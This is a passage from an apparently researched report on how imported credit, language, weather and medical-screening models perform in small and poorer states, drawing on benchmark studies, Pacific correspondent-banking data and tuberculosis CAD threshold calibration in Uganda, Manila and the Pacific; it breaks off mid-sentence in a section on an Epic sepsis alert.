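The bank expects 40 defaults from its 800 loans and gets 55. A careful manager traces the extra 15 to the shopkeepers and stops lending to that group. The following year the bank makes 700 loans, expects 35 defaults and gets 35. Judging by its records, the model now seems perfectly calibrated, even though the bank is still turning away 190 hotel workers who would have repaid.

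A bank's records show the money it lost on defaults, but not the money it would have earned from rejected applicants who would have repaid. Corrections based on those records therefore tend to make the bank stricter. The bank loses from this too. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $1,000, lending to the hotel workers would have earned $19,000 and cost $10,000, a net gain of $9,000.

Training a new model on the bank's own loans would not fix the problem, since the data would contain few hotel workers, if any. The bank might have lent to a few because they had large savings or a manager who knew them, but their good repayment would be weak evidence about the rest. Jamaica's local score may have a milder version of this gap. Creditinfo built it on its bureau's records, which cover people someone had agreed to lend to. From October 2013, the imported score may have influenced some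 of those lending decisions.

Statisticians use "reject inference" to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. These methods rely on assumptions about how refused applicants resemble accepted ones, and that resemblance is in doubt when the model comes from another economy. Another lender's records can supply real outcomes if it accepted people the first lender refused. In Jamaica, those lenders would often be microfinance firms, hire-purchase shops and partner plans, whose records mostly don't reach the credit bureaus. Without such records, the bank has to lend to some of the applicants its model rejects, ideally chosen at random.

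### When the bank's calculation is right

The bank that refuses hotel workers would profit from discovering its mistake. The foreign banks that stopped handling payments for Pacific states may have made no mistake, which makes their withdrawal a useful contrast even though AI played no known part in it. Between 2011 and 2022 the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 60% in the South Pacific and about 30% worldwide, according to Davies, in *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific*, an article from Australia's central bank. Changes over the period varied by country:

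| Country | Correspondent links | Number of payments | Value of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timor-Leste | −78% | +74% | +149% |
| Fiji | −66% | +43% | +61% |
| Vanuatu | −65% | +38% | +14% |
| Solomon Islands | −57% | +30% | +641% |
| Papua New Guinea | −56% | +126% | −26% |
| Samoa | −52% | +39% | +278% |
| Tonga | −49% | +28% | −33% |

The number of payments rose in all seven countries, so falling demand does not explain why the banks left. But the percentage of links a country lost is a poor guide to harm. Timor-Leste and Fiji lost the largest shares, yet Davies cites assessments by the International Monetary Fund that neither was under significant pressure. Most banks in Fiji are large foreign ones, which can often use their parent company's connections. In Tonga, which lost the smallest share, two small banks had recently lost their US dollar accounts.

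Country risk ratings explain part of the withdrawal, and some of them may be wrong. According to the Pacific Islands Forum's *The Decline of Correspondent Banking in Pacific Island Countries* (2023), compiled by World Bank staff and consultants, assessors judge the risk of money laundering and terrorist financing by the level of criminal threat, the country's vulnerability and the consequences of abuse. Pacific states generally have little organised crime, but they score badly on vulnerability because they put international rules into practice less fully. Assessors also often treat the consequences as equally serious whether a transfer is $100 or $1 million. A small country can therefore receive a high risk rating even though little dirty money could pass through it.

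More specific evidence points to lower risk for ordinary families. Australia's financial intelligence agency studied money sent to the Pacific Islands through remittance firms and rated the overall risk low. A New Zealand study rated it medium, but low for family transfers under NZ$1,000. A bank that applies one country rating to every customer would miss the lower risk of these small transfers, much as an imported credit model misjudges seasonal workers.

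Better ratings might not have stopped the banks from withdrawing. The World Bank reports that a later diagnostic study attributed the withdrawals more to lack of scale than to compliance or perceived risk. Other research in the Pacific Islands Forum report found that countries with more corruption and weaker controls lost more links, so compliance matters too. The two causes are hard to separate because much of the cost of checking a foreign bank is the same whether it sends a thousand payments or a million.

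Suppose an account costs a correspondent bank $200,000 a year to monitor and earns $2 per payment. If an island sends 30,000 payments a year, the bank earns $60,000 and loses $140,000. Even with a flawless model of money-laundering risk, the bank could be right to close the account. Its calculation leaves out the harm to the island. The Pacific Islands Forum report found statistical evidence that losing correspondent banks had hurt exports.

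If four such islands sent their payments through one shared account with the same monitoring cost, they would bring in $240,000 and the bank would make a profit. The World Bank and Pacific governments are exploring a similar idea, a regional payments system with common standards and shared services. Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, told Pacific leaders, "Together you have scale, separately it will be a problem," according to The Star's *World Bank approves $68 million cross-border bank lifeline for remote Pacific Islands* (2024). The project includes a standby facility to keep payments moving until such a system exists. The facility may be needed, since the Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* reports that the number of correspondents has fallen to "unsustainably low levels".

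## What country-by-country benchmarks show about language models and weather models

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or cases with known answers. Anyone with access to a model can test it on one, which avoids the gaps in lenders' records. Benchmarks also ease the shortage of local cases, because a researcher can ask a language model as many questions about Tuvalu as about India if somebody has published the answers.

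### How an average hides a small country

Benchmarks often report a single worldwide score that weights each country by the number of questions about it. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge drawn from Wikipedia, 78% of the questions concern North America. Models do worst on Africa and Asia, but those questions hardly affect the total. A model that answered 80% of the North American questions correctly and 20% of the others would still score 67%. If an island had ten questions in a set of 10,000, a model that got all ten wrong instead of two would score only 0.08 percentage points lower overall.

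To split a benchmark by country, researchers label each question with the country it concerns and score each country separately. Ideally they ask the same questions about every country, so that a low score can't be due to harder questions. Each country's score is less precise than the total because it is based on fewer questions. With 120 questions and a score of 40%, the 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 49%.

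*TiEBe* (2025) contains more than 23,000 questions about notable events, taken from Wikipedia pages that review each year in a particular place. Places whose pages are missing or list too few events get no score, and these probably include many small states.

### Recall of national statistics

In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 language models for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and maternal deaths. Each model answered 2,225 questions covering about 200 countries. The error for each answer was the gap between it and the true figure, divided by the larger of those two numbers, so an answer that was half or double the true figure had an error of 0.5.

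The average error was 0.35 for high-income countries and 0.48 for low-income ones. By region, it ranged from 0.32 in North America to 0.46 in Sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income.

Population correlated only weakly with error (−0.14), less than output per worker did (−0.40). The World Bank classed no small state as low-income in 2022, so the worst scores probably belong to larger countries. But East Asia and the Pacific, which includes the Pacific small states, was often among the regions with the highest errors.

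The way Moayeri and colleagues measured error may exaggerate the gap for some statistics. If a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. If a country emits 10 tonnes per person, the same miss of 0.1 tonnes gives an error of 0.01. Carbon dioxide emissions were among the statistics with the largest differences between groups.

The models in this test, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Google's first Gemini, date from 2023 and have long been superseded. Much newer models still show a gap. For *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics and asked each one about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 answered 66% to 79% of the British and American questions correctly, but only 28% or 29% of the Nigerian questions when asked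 in English. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

Nigeria has more than 200 million people, so a small population can't explain its low score. Language explains only part of it. Averaged over the study's eight models, asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered Nigeria's score by 9 percentage points, but even in English Nigeria trailed the other two countries by 30 points. Letting models answer Yorùbá questions in English raised the score by only about 2 points.

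Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models learn few of these figures because the figures appear in tables in PDF reports, while most training text is prose. Models struggle with numbers about little-known places even within a rich country. The researchers cite a test on American counties in which models answered 56.8% of narrative questions correctly but less than 15.5% of numerical ones.

When the researchers tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries, it correctly answered 98% of questions about politics and 96% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about statistics. A purchasing officer who tries out a model by asking for a country's capital and president could therefore greatly overestimate what it knows about that country's health or economy.

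The Nigerian result rests on a narrow base, since 81 of the 100 answers come from one survey report. Afolabi and colleagues argue that outdated training data is not the cause, because the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census than on those about 2024, but only three questions used that census. The scoring also requires a nearly exact figure, so a close estimate that would score well in *WorldBench* counts as wrong.

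### Predicting what people feel and believe

A ministry that can't afford an opinion survey may be tempted to use a language model instead. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, using survey data on 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave four models facts about each person, such as income, health, job and country, and asked the models to estimate the person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale.

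The average error was between 1.57 and 1.80 points for the language models and 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to data from other people in the same survey. The comparison mainly shows how much a ministry would gain from having survey data.

The errors were larger in poorer countries with less internet use, and they took two forms. In the first, the models made countries look too similar. After adjusting for people's circumstances, the survey showed countries ranging from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above, but the models mostly kept them within half a point. A ministry could correct this first error with one local average.

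The models also predicted that satisfaction rises with income at nearly the same rate everywhere, although it rises much faster in less developed countries. Adjusting the average prediction would not fix this. A ministry in one of those countries that used the predictions to plan cash payments would underestimate how much poverty affects people's satisfaction.

The researchers suspected that models rely on similarity of wording. To test this, they gave the models made-up research about pairs of absurd experiences, such as hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion. The research linked one experience in each pair to high life satisfaction and the other to low satisfaction. They then asked the models about people with five new experiences, whose descriptions shifted gradually from the wording of one experience in the pair to that of the other.

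Predictions from GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 also moved gradually, and they reversed when the researchers swapped which experience was good. Unrelated text in the same style did not have this effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed only a weak trend, which could have been due to chance.

This is good evidence that wording can drive predictions, but weaker evidence that it caused the errors in real countries. A person with no other information might also guess that similar-sounding experiences have similar effects. Relying on wording is riskier when a familiar word has a different local meaning. For example, a hotel worker between seasons may be "unemployed" in a survey but not have the worry that usually comes with unemployment in a large economy.

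*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports better results on another question. In a survey of 125 countries, 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but respondents thought that only 43% of others would. Powdthavee and Geiger asked models to predict this perceived share for each country, first from the country's name alone, then from its name and the actual share of its people who were willing to pay.

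| Model | Average error, name only | Average error with local willingness added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 points | 5.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 points | 13.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 points | 14.9 points |

Adding the local figure improved two models' predictions and worsened those of the other two, which gave it too much weight. A deployer therefore can't assume that local data will improve a prediction. The figure also comes from a survey, and a country that can afford to ask people about their own willingness could ask how willing they think others are at little extra cost.

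Errors tended to be smaller in countries with higher incomes and more internet use, but these two factors explained only 8% to 27% of the variation between countries, depending on the model. The choice of model mattered more. Claude's average error was about 5 points and Gemini's about 15 when both had all the background data. Developers have since released stronger models than any in the two opinion studies, so the errors may now be smaller, but models still need to be checked against local answers.

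### Tasks without a clear gap

Not every test finds that models do worse in poor or small countries. In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) gave models the time in one city and asked for the time in another. They used 289 cities in 217 countries and territories, and tested eight models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, all since replaced by newer models. The largest Llama 3 model did best, answering correctly 56% of the time. It did well on African cities and worse on those in North America and Oceania, with no clear pattern by income or population.

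Daylight saving may be part of the reason. Most African countries don't use it, and mistakes about it caused a quarter of the errors the researchers examined in a harder version of the task, where the model also had to add some hours.

Familiarity with the place names mattered more than wealth. The researchers measured how predictable the sentence "I live in [city], [country]" was for each model. The largest Llama 3 was correct about 54% of the time when both names were fairly predictable and 30% when both were very unpredictable. A model may therefore do better on a famous island than on an obscure city in a large country.

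The model often failed to use information it had. When the researchers asked directly, it gave the correct time zone for 90% of the places. Adding the time zones to the question raised its score on the harder version to 76%.

Other tests of recall do show a gap. Scores in *TiEBe* rise with national income and human development, and drop sharply in Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that every model tested checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South.

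These tests suggest that deployers should worry most about detailed figures, local events and how people's circumstances relate to their feelings. Basic facts that appear in many texts, such as capitals and time zones, seem safer, although a model may still combine them wrongly.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model that lacks a local fact does less harm if it declines to answer. An official might put a plausible but false number in a budget, but could call the statistics office if the model gave no answer. Accuracy scores often don't reflect this difference. Afolabi and colleagues count refusals and false figures as equally wrong, and they instructed models to give only the answer, which discouraged warnings. Moayeri and colleagues excluded refusals from their error figures.

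A model can score lower because it is more cautious. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), accuracy fell from 71.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 61.9% for the later Claude Opus 4.8. The paper attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model.

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm does not split its test by country, so the results can't show whether models guess more often about small states.

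Even if a model guesses at the same rate everywhere when it doesn't know the answer, people in poorly covered countries get more false answers. Suppose it can correctly answer 75 of 100 questions about a large country and 30 of 100 about a small one. That leaves 25 questions it might guess on for the large country and 70 for the small one.

| Country and guessing rate | Correct | False | No answer | Share of answers that are false |
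|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large country, 59% | 75 | 15 | 10 | 16% |
| Small country, 59% | 30 | 41 | 29 | 58% |
| Large country, 4% | 75 | 1 | 24 | 1% |
| Small country, 4% | 30 | 3 | 67 | 9% |

A low guessing rate would help a deployer in the small country far more than one in the large country. If two models correctly answer a similar number of local questions, the deployer in the small country should choose the one with the lower guessing rate, even if the other has a slightly higher overall score.

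An answer that cites a source may still be a guess. Moayeri and colleagues found 650 answers that mentioned the World Bank, and the average error in those answers was 0.465, no better than in answers without a citation. Asking the same question several times can help a little in spotting errors. For population figures, the models' answers varied more for countries where their errors were larger, with a correlation of 0.75. There was no such relation for output per worker, so a model can repeat the same wrong number.

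### Advice that assumes a large country's institutions

A model's advice can also be harmful even when it contains no false facts. Suppose a Jamaican whose bank has refused a loan asks a model what to do and is advised to apply to another lender. That may be sensible where lenders use different credit bureaus, but most Jamaican banks rely on the same one, so the applicant would do better to correct any mistake in the record first.

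That answer depends on an institution the model never mentions, and the user may not know that other countries work differently. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Getting the model to guess less often would not help either, because it is not missing an answer.

The evidence for this failure is mostly indirect. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models mention American people, places and products more than those of any other country, even when the question is not in English. The single income pattern in the well-being study is also indirect evidence. But these results don't show how often advice about loans, medicine or law would fail in a small state. To measure that, researchers could ask models for advice on common local problems and have local professionals mark every step that depends on a service or rule the country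 lacks.

Telling a language model where the user lives is an obvious remedy, but it can make the model mention the user's country when the request has nothing to do with location. Col and Chan (2026) tested this with 193 countries and five models in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*. The models almost never mentioned the country when they weren't given a location, but when they were, Llama 3.1 did so in up to 32% of answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, in 4% to 16%. The effect was strongest for Oceania. For example, when the user's location was Kiribati, a request for a metaphor about time produced one about the tide in Kiribati.

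Local references are mostly harmless in a metaphor, but they could make advice look more local than it is. A loan guide that mentions Tarawa, the capital of Kiribati, may still describe American lending rules. A deployer should still name the country, since the model can't account for local institutions otherwise, but the deployer should judge the advice by whether its steps work there.

### Whether web search closes the gap

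Web search should help a language model most when the fact it lacks is already online. *WorldBench* tested one model, from the company Cohere, with and without web retrieval. Retrieval cut the model's average error from 0.42 to 0.23 and the gap between the best and worst income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. Its accuracy became more even across income groups, but the error was still too large for the model to be reliable for any of them.

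That result is encouraging for published statistics, but it comes from one old model. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* included models with retrieval and still found a regional gap. Kerche and colleagues cite another study in which Google search made Gemini slightly more accurate on cultural questions but more likely to choose stereotypes.

For their own study of where search results come from, they wrote questions about 1,901 recent events in nine Latin American countries and sent them to three search engines and four language models with web search. For local people asking in their own language, an average of 41.3% of the news outlets the search engines returned were domestic. The share was 3.6 percentage points lower for GPT-4o mini and 11.6 points lower for Perplexity's Sonar, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 3 in between.

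The study measures where sources come from, not whether the answers are right. A foreign news agency may report a local election accurately even when a domestic paper gets it wrong. The models are also old, and newer ones may search differently. Still, a user who relies on foreign outlets could miss local details.

None of the nine countries is a small state, but the differences between them suggest that small states would fare worse. The domestic share generally rose with the number of websites registered in a country, and it averaged more than half only in Brazil and Argentina. A search engine has little to find in a state with one newspaper and a few government sites. It also can't find statistics that nobody has published, a common problem in small island states.

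### Weather models, territory by territory

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over hours and days. Developers usually judge them by their average error over the whole globe, which hides errors in small places just as an average over questions does. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) scored six models separately for 231 countries and territories. The models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi, NeuralGCM, Spherical CNN and one by Ryan Keisler, all published between 2022 and 2024.

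The researchers compared forecasts for 2020 with a reconstruction of that year's weather. For air temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, GraphCast's error in forecasts 12 hours ahead differed by 0.5°C between its best and worst territories. The difference grew to 1.1°C at three days and 4.5°C at ten days. FuXi had the smallest difference at ten days, 3.9°C.

Unlike most of the language tests, this one found that every model's error rose with national income in forecasts two or more days ahead. This is probably because many poorer countries lie in the tropics, where temperatures change less from day to day and are easier to predict accurately.

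A forecast can have a low error and still be of little use. Suppose temperatures on an island usually stay within 1°C of the seasonal average, while those in a continental city often differ from it by 8°C. A forecast with an error of 1°C on the island would be little better than using the seasonal average, but an error of 3°C in the city would be a large improvement. A fair comparison would measure how much each forecast improves on the local seasonal average.

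*SAFE* counts small islands as land, but its published results give the gaps between territories and no errors for individual islands. Those errors would be hard to interpret anyway, because each grid cell is about 165 kilometres across near the equator. Barbados would fill less than 2% of one, so its score would mostly reflect the air over the surrounding sea. Masi and Balestriero tested two quantities, temperature and pressure patterns high above the ground, which also reveal little about rain in a valley or wind at a harbour. The results therefore don't show whether a minister should trust a foreign cyclone model.

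An island's weather office can check everyday forecasts much faster than a hospital can check a heart-risk calculator, because one station provides a result every day, however few people live nearby. Cyclone forecasts take longer to check, since an island may go ten years without a direct hit. Good forecasts on ordinary days are only weak evidence of how well a model will forecast a cyclone.

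## What field reports show about medical AI in use

Benchmarks only score a model's answers, while field reports from clinics and screening programmes show some of what happens when staff act on those answers. They record how many people a system flags, how many follow-up tests staff carry out and what the work costs. Software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis is a useful case because health workers already use it in many countries, including several small Pacific states.

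### From a score to a sputum test

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs. In a screening programme, a technician X-rays each person, and software scores the image from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, depending on the product. People who score above a threshold cough up a sample of sputum, which a laboratory tests for the bacterium to confirm whether they have the disease.

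The software's score is not the probability that a person has tuberculosis. In Uganda, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) found tuberculosis in 24% of the people they tested who had scored 0.9 or higher, and in 2.5% of those who had scored between 0.4 and 0.59 (*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*).

WHO recommends software that detects tuberculosis on X-rays for people aged 15 and over, but sets no universal threshold for flagging an X-ray. *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (WHO, 2021) reports that the same product at the same threshold had very different sensitivity and specificity in different settings. People found through community screening tend to have milder disease than those who go to a clinic because they feel ill, so their X-rays look more normal. HIV can also make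 tuberculosis harder to see. Where the disease is rarer, a larger share of the X-rays flagged at any fixed threshold are false alarms.

Scars from past tuberculosis can cause the opposite error, a false positive. In *Beyond overall accuracy*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) report how one product performed at a threshold of 0.5 on people in a South African sample who did not currently have tuberculosis. It cleared 87% of those who had never had the disease, but only 37% of those who had. Using a threshold set in a country where few people have had tuberculosis could therefore send many healthy people for tests in a country where many have.

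Thresholds don't carry over between products either. At a score of 0.5, the 12 products tested on that South African sample caught from less than half to 89% of cases. An update can also shift a product's scores. Chen and colleagues describe a new version of the Lunit software that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold after the update would have cut specificity from 46% to 23%, giving a clinic many more false alarms.

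### What a lower threshold buys

Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, tested version 7 of the CAD4TB software on 1,439 South Africans. At the developer's threshold of 50, the software caught 62% of cases. To catch 90%, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 5. They cite a survey in Lesotho, one of the larger small states, where the software caught at least 90% at a threshold of 9.

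They then estimated the cost of screening 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis:

| Who gets a sputum test | Tests | Cases found | Cost per case found and treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | $4,698 |
| People above a threshold of 5 | 5,545 | 59 | $3,745 |
| People above a threshold of 24 | 2,987 | 50 | $2,940 |
| People above a threshold of 50 | 1,082 | 40 | $2,207 |

Testing everyone still finds only 65 cases because the sputum test misses some too. The developer's threshold has the lowest cost per case but misses the most people, so a ministry that judged the programme by cost per case alone would choose it. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 5 would find 19 more cases for about $131,000, or $6,900 each. That may be worth paying, since the estimate leaves out the people untreated patients infect.

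The researchers selected people with and without tuberculosis separately, which can bias estimates of accuracy, so the exact figures may not hold in a real programme, even in South Africa.

### One threshold or four in Uganda

Sung and colleagues asked whether different groups should have different thresholds. Between June 2022 and March 2024, their teams X-rayed 52,835 people near health centres, markets and transport hubs around Kampala, whether or not they had symptoms. qXR software, version 3.2, scored the X-rays. For most of the study, the teams asked anyone who scored at least 0.1 for sputum, and 382 of the 7,219 people with valid results tested positive.

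Men were about four times as likely as women to test positive. Older people had tuberculosis about as often as younger ones but were nearly three times as likely to have an abnormal X-ray, probably because they more often had other lung conditions. The same score therefore meant a different risk for a young man than for an older woman.

For each group, the researchers looked for the score at which about 2% of people would test positive. At that score, a programme needs 50 tests to find one case. The resulting thresholds were 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. They compared these with a single threshold of 0.65, which had the same specificity:

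| Thresholds | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 75.0% | 96.1% |
| Four, by age and sex | 76.9% | 96.1% |

The gain is about two extra cases found for every 100 people with the disease. The evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. In a second comparison, which allowed up to 100 tests per case, the gain was 1.6 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance. The researchers also chose the thresholds and measured their accuracy on the same people, which favours the more flexible option. Even if the gain is real, on an island with 20 cases, four thresholds would find only one extra person in every two or three rounds of screening.

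The figure of 50 tests per case applies only to people right at the threshold. Among people who scored 0.6 or more, it took about seven tests to find a case. Among those who scored between 0.1 and 0.19, it took 127. Programme staff who look only at the average number of tests per case could easily underestimate how many tests it would take to find each additional case if they lowered the threshold.

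### How a Manila project set its threshold

WHO's toolkit describes a formal calibration study, in which everyone gives sputum whatever their score. Many programmes can't afford that. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières used in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila. The charity sent a truck with an X-ray machine into neighbourhoods about three times a week.

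1. **Copy the radiologists.** Before the software arrived, radiologists on the truck had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for a sputum test. The team ran those 641 X-rays through CAD4TB and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a threshold there would have referred the same share. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to avoid missing cases.
2. **Work out what the laboratory can handle.** It could test 30 referrals a day, and the truck screened up to 87 people, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them.
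3. **Check the workload early.** In the first two weeks, the software referred 37.5% of 88 people. A threshold of 28 would have referred 33%, so the team moved to 28.
4. **Look at the people just above the threshold.** After almost eight months, the team compared test results by score. Of the people who scored 28 to 31, 1.5% had tuberculosis, compared with 3.5% of those who scored 32 to 35. The team raised the threshold to 32.

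| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Positive among those tested | Cases per 100 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 6% | 2.3 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 15% | 4.9 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 17% | 4.2 |

Carnimeo and colleagues estimate that the last move would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of 340 known cases (2%). That is 57 tests avoided for each missed case, close to the limit of 50 that the Ugandan researchers used.

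The number of cases per 100 people screened then fell by about 14%, much more than the 2% the team had expected. A drop that large could just about happen by chance, and the truck may also have visited neighbourhoods with less disease. But the threshold may have caused more cases to be missed than the team estimated.

Using the manufacturer's threshold would probably have been worse. Carnimeo and colleagues give that threshold as 60 for version 7, although Scott and colleagues give it as 50. At 60, the project would have missed 88 of the 340 known cases, or 26%. The paper's discussion gives the loss as 15.5%, but that figure covers only the cases lost by raising the threshold from 50 to 60.

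The project bought two more machines for testing sputum and hired two more technicians. Two specialists trained at the manufacturer's headquarters in the Netherlands, then spent three weeks teaching the local team. The paper gives no prices, so another ministry can copy the method but can't work out a budget from it.

### Whether the staff accepted it

The researchers interviewed ten health workers and five managers and officials. Most of the doubts concerned individual patients. Staff lost confidence when the software cleared an X-ray on which they could see something wrong, and one rated their confidence at 70 out of 100. Staff valued being able to overrule the software and refer a patient anyway.

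Staff grew more confident as they gained experience and saw the project's figures. They at first resisted a higher threshold, but became convinced that it would miss few people when they saw the results by score. It also helped that they could change the threshold again if the results got worse.

The interviews ended in April 2023, before the threshold rose to 32 in July. The interviews are good evidence of how staff felt about the method, but they can't show directly how staff felt about the final setting. Most of the researchers also worked for Médecins Sans Frontières or its research centre, Epicentre, so colleagues may have held back some criticism.

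### What an island programme could copy

An island programme could copy the laboratory calculation straight away, since it does not require data from tuberculosis patients. If a team X-rays 70 people a day and the laboratory can test ten samples a day, the threshold must be set so that no more than one person in seven is referred. The early workload check is almost as easy, since it was done with 88 people in Manila.

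Matching the radiologists' referral rate requires a few hundred digital X-rays and someone qualified to read them. A country without a radiologist could send old images to one abroad. That radiologist's referral rate would be only a starting point, because he or she may be used to patients with different lung diseases.

The fourth step is the hardest because a small state might need many years to collect as many test results as Manila, which had 820 from people who scored between 28 and 35. Only 19 of those were positive. Neighbouring states could pool their results if they used the same version of the same product, but they might still need different thresholds if their rates of past tuberculosis or HIV differed.

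A formal calibration study would be harder still, because WHO's toolkit requires 138 confirmed cases to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points. To find that many, a programme must screen 6,900 people if 2% have tuberculosis, or 27,600 if 0.5% do. At the lower rate, even testing all 11,000 people in Tuvalu would find only about 55 cases. If the software detected 18 of 20 cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

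The toolkit also allows a programme to use stored X-rays from 138 known patients and 138 people without the disease. This suits a small state better, because the X-rays can come from many years of records. But clinic X-rays come from people who were ill enough to seek care. A threshold that catches 90% of these patients would miss a larger share of the milder cases in a village, so WHO advises against using clinic records to calibrate community screening.

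### Software already in use in the Pacific

By September 2023, UNDP had bought portable X-ray machines with this kind of software for Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Samoa, Tuvalu and Vanuatu, with more on the way for Palau and Tonga. UNDP's *New health technologies bring hope to the fight against TB* (2023) explains the appeal. Tuvalu has one tuberculosis doctor, and a screening trip to its outer islands can take a month because ferries are rare. One technician can carry the new machine, and the software gives a result within a minute.

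UNDP gives no accuracy figures, and no programme in the Pacific appears to have published any. Without them, outsiders cannot tell what share of cases the software misses or how many healthy people it flags because of old scars. It is also unclear whether the programmes set thresholds locally or kept the manufacturer's.

A radiographer on a screening project in Papua New Guinea says in the Burnet Institute's *Burnet project expands access to multiple-disease screening in PNG* (2025) that the team collects sputum from anyone whose AI score is above 0.5. The project reached more than 1,340 people in a year, and more than 30 began treatment for tuberculosis or other conditions. The same threshold caught an estimated 79% of cases in Uganda, but the Burnet Institute does not name its product, so that figure may not apply in Papua New Guinea.

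A false positive may also do more harm in the Pacific than in Manila, where it led to a sputum test. UNDP describes a faster route, in which a patient with a positive X-ray and matching symptoms can start treatment the same day. This could save lives on an island that is weeks from a laboratory. But if old scars caused the positive X-ray and the cough has another cause, someone without tuberculosis could take tuberculosis drugs for months. How often that happens depends on the software's specificity in these countries, which is unknown.

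The machines may be worth using anyway, since without them programmes would often screen far fewer people. But each programme could publish how many people it X-rayed, how many scored above the threshold and how many of those tested positive. Those figures would at least show how common false alarms are.

### The people nobody tested

Field reports are most informative about workload, cost and what happens to people the system flags. They are much less informative about people it clears, because few programmes test them. In Uganda, 83% of participants scored below 0.1 and gave no sputum. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them had tuberculosis, based partly on another Ugandan study. On that assumption, a threshold of 0.5 catches 79% of cases. If the true share is 0.3%, the national average, it catches only 66%. This difference in estimated sensitivity is about seven times as large as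 the change from using four thresholds instead of one.

The Manila estimate of seven missed cases has the same weakness, because it counts only people who had a test. People below the threshold gave sputum only if they had symptoms or a radiologist referred them, and both routes can miss the disease. In a study in rural South Africa that Chen and colleagues cite, almost 80% of confirmed cases had no symptoms, and expert radiologists judged 19 of 99 X-rays from people with the disease to be normal. A programme that relied on X-rays and symptoms could miss such people for years without its records showing the problem.

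In Lesotho, the estimated prevalence of the disease ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how researchers treated people without a test result. That threefold difference would change which threshold looked best.

Chen and colleagues recommend testing a random sample of the people whom the software clears. This works well for finding large errors. If 200 such people all test negative, the true rate of tuberculosis among them is probably below 1.5%. But the Ugandan estimates depended on whether the rate was 0.1% or 0.3%, and a small state would need thousands of tests to tell those apart. The sputum test can also miss cases. In one study of people who lived with a tuberculosis patient, a single routine test found only seven of 23.

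### A sepsis alert that varied within one country

When imported software performs badly on an island, the difference between countries may not be the reason. An American hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it, all with the same model weights.

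Independent tests were often disappointing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a feature. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order may add little.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92. The second did better in all four, but its results still varied. The last two columns of this table use whatever score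 caught 60% of sepsis cases in each place:

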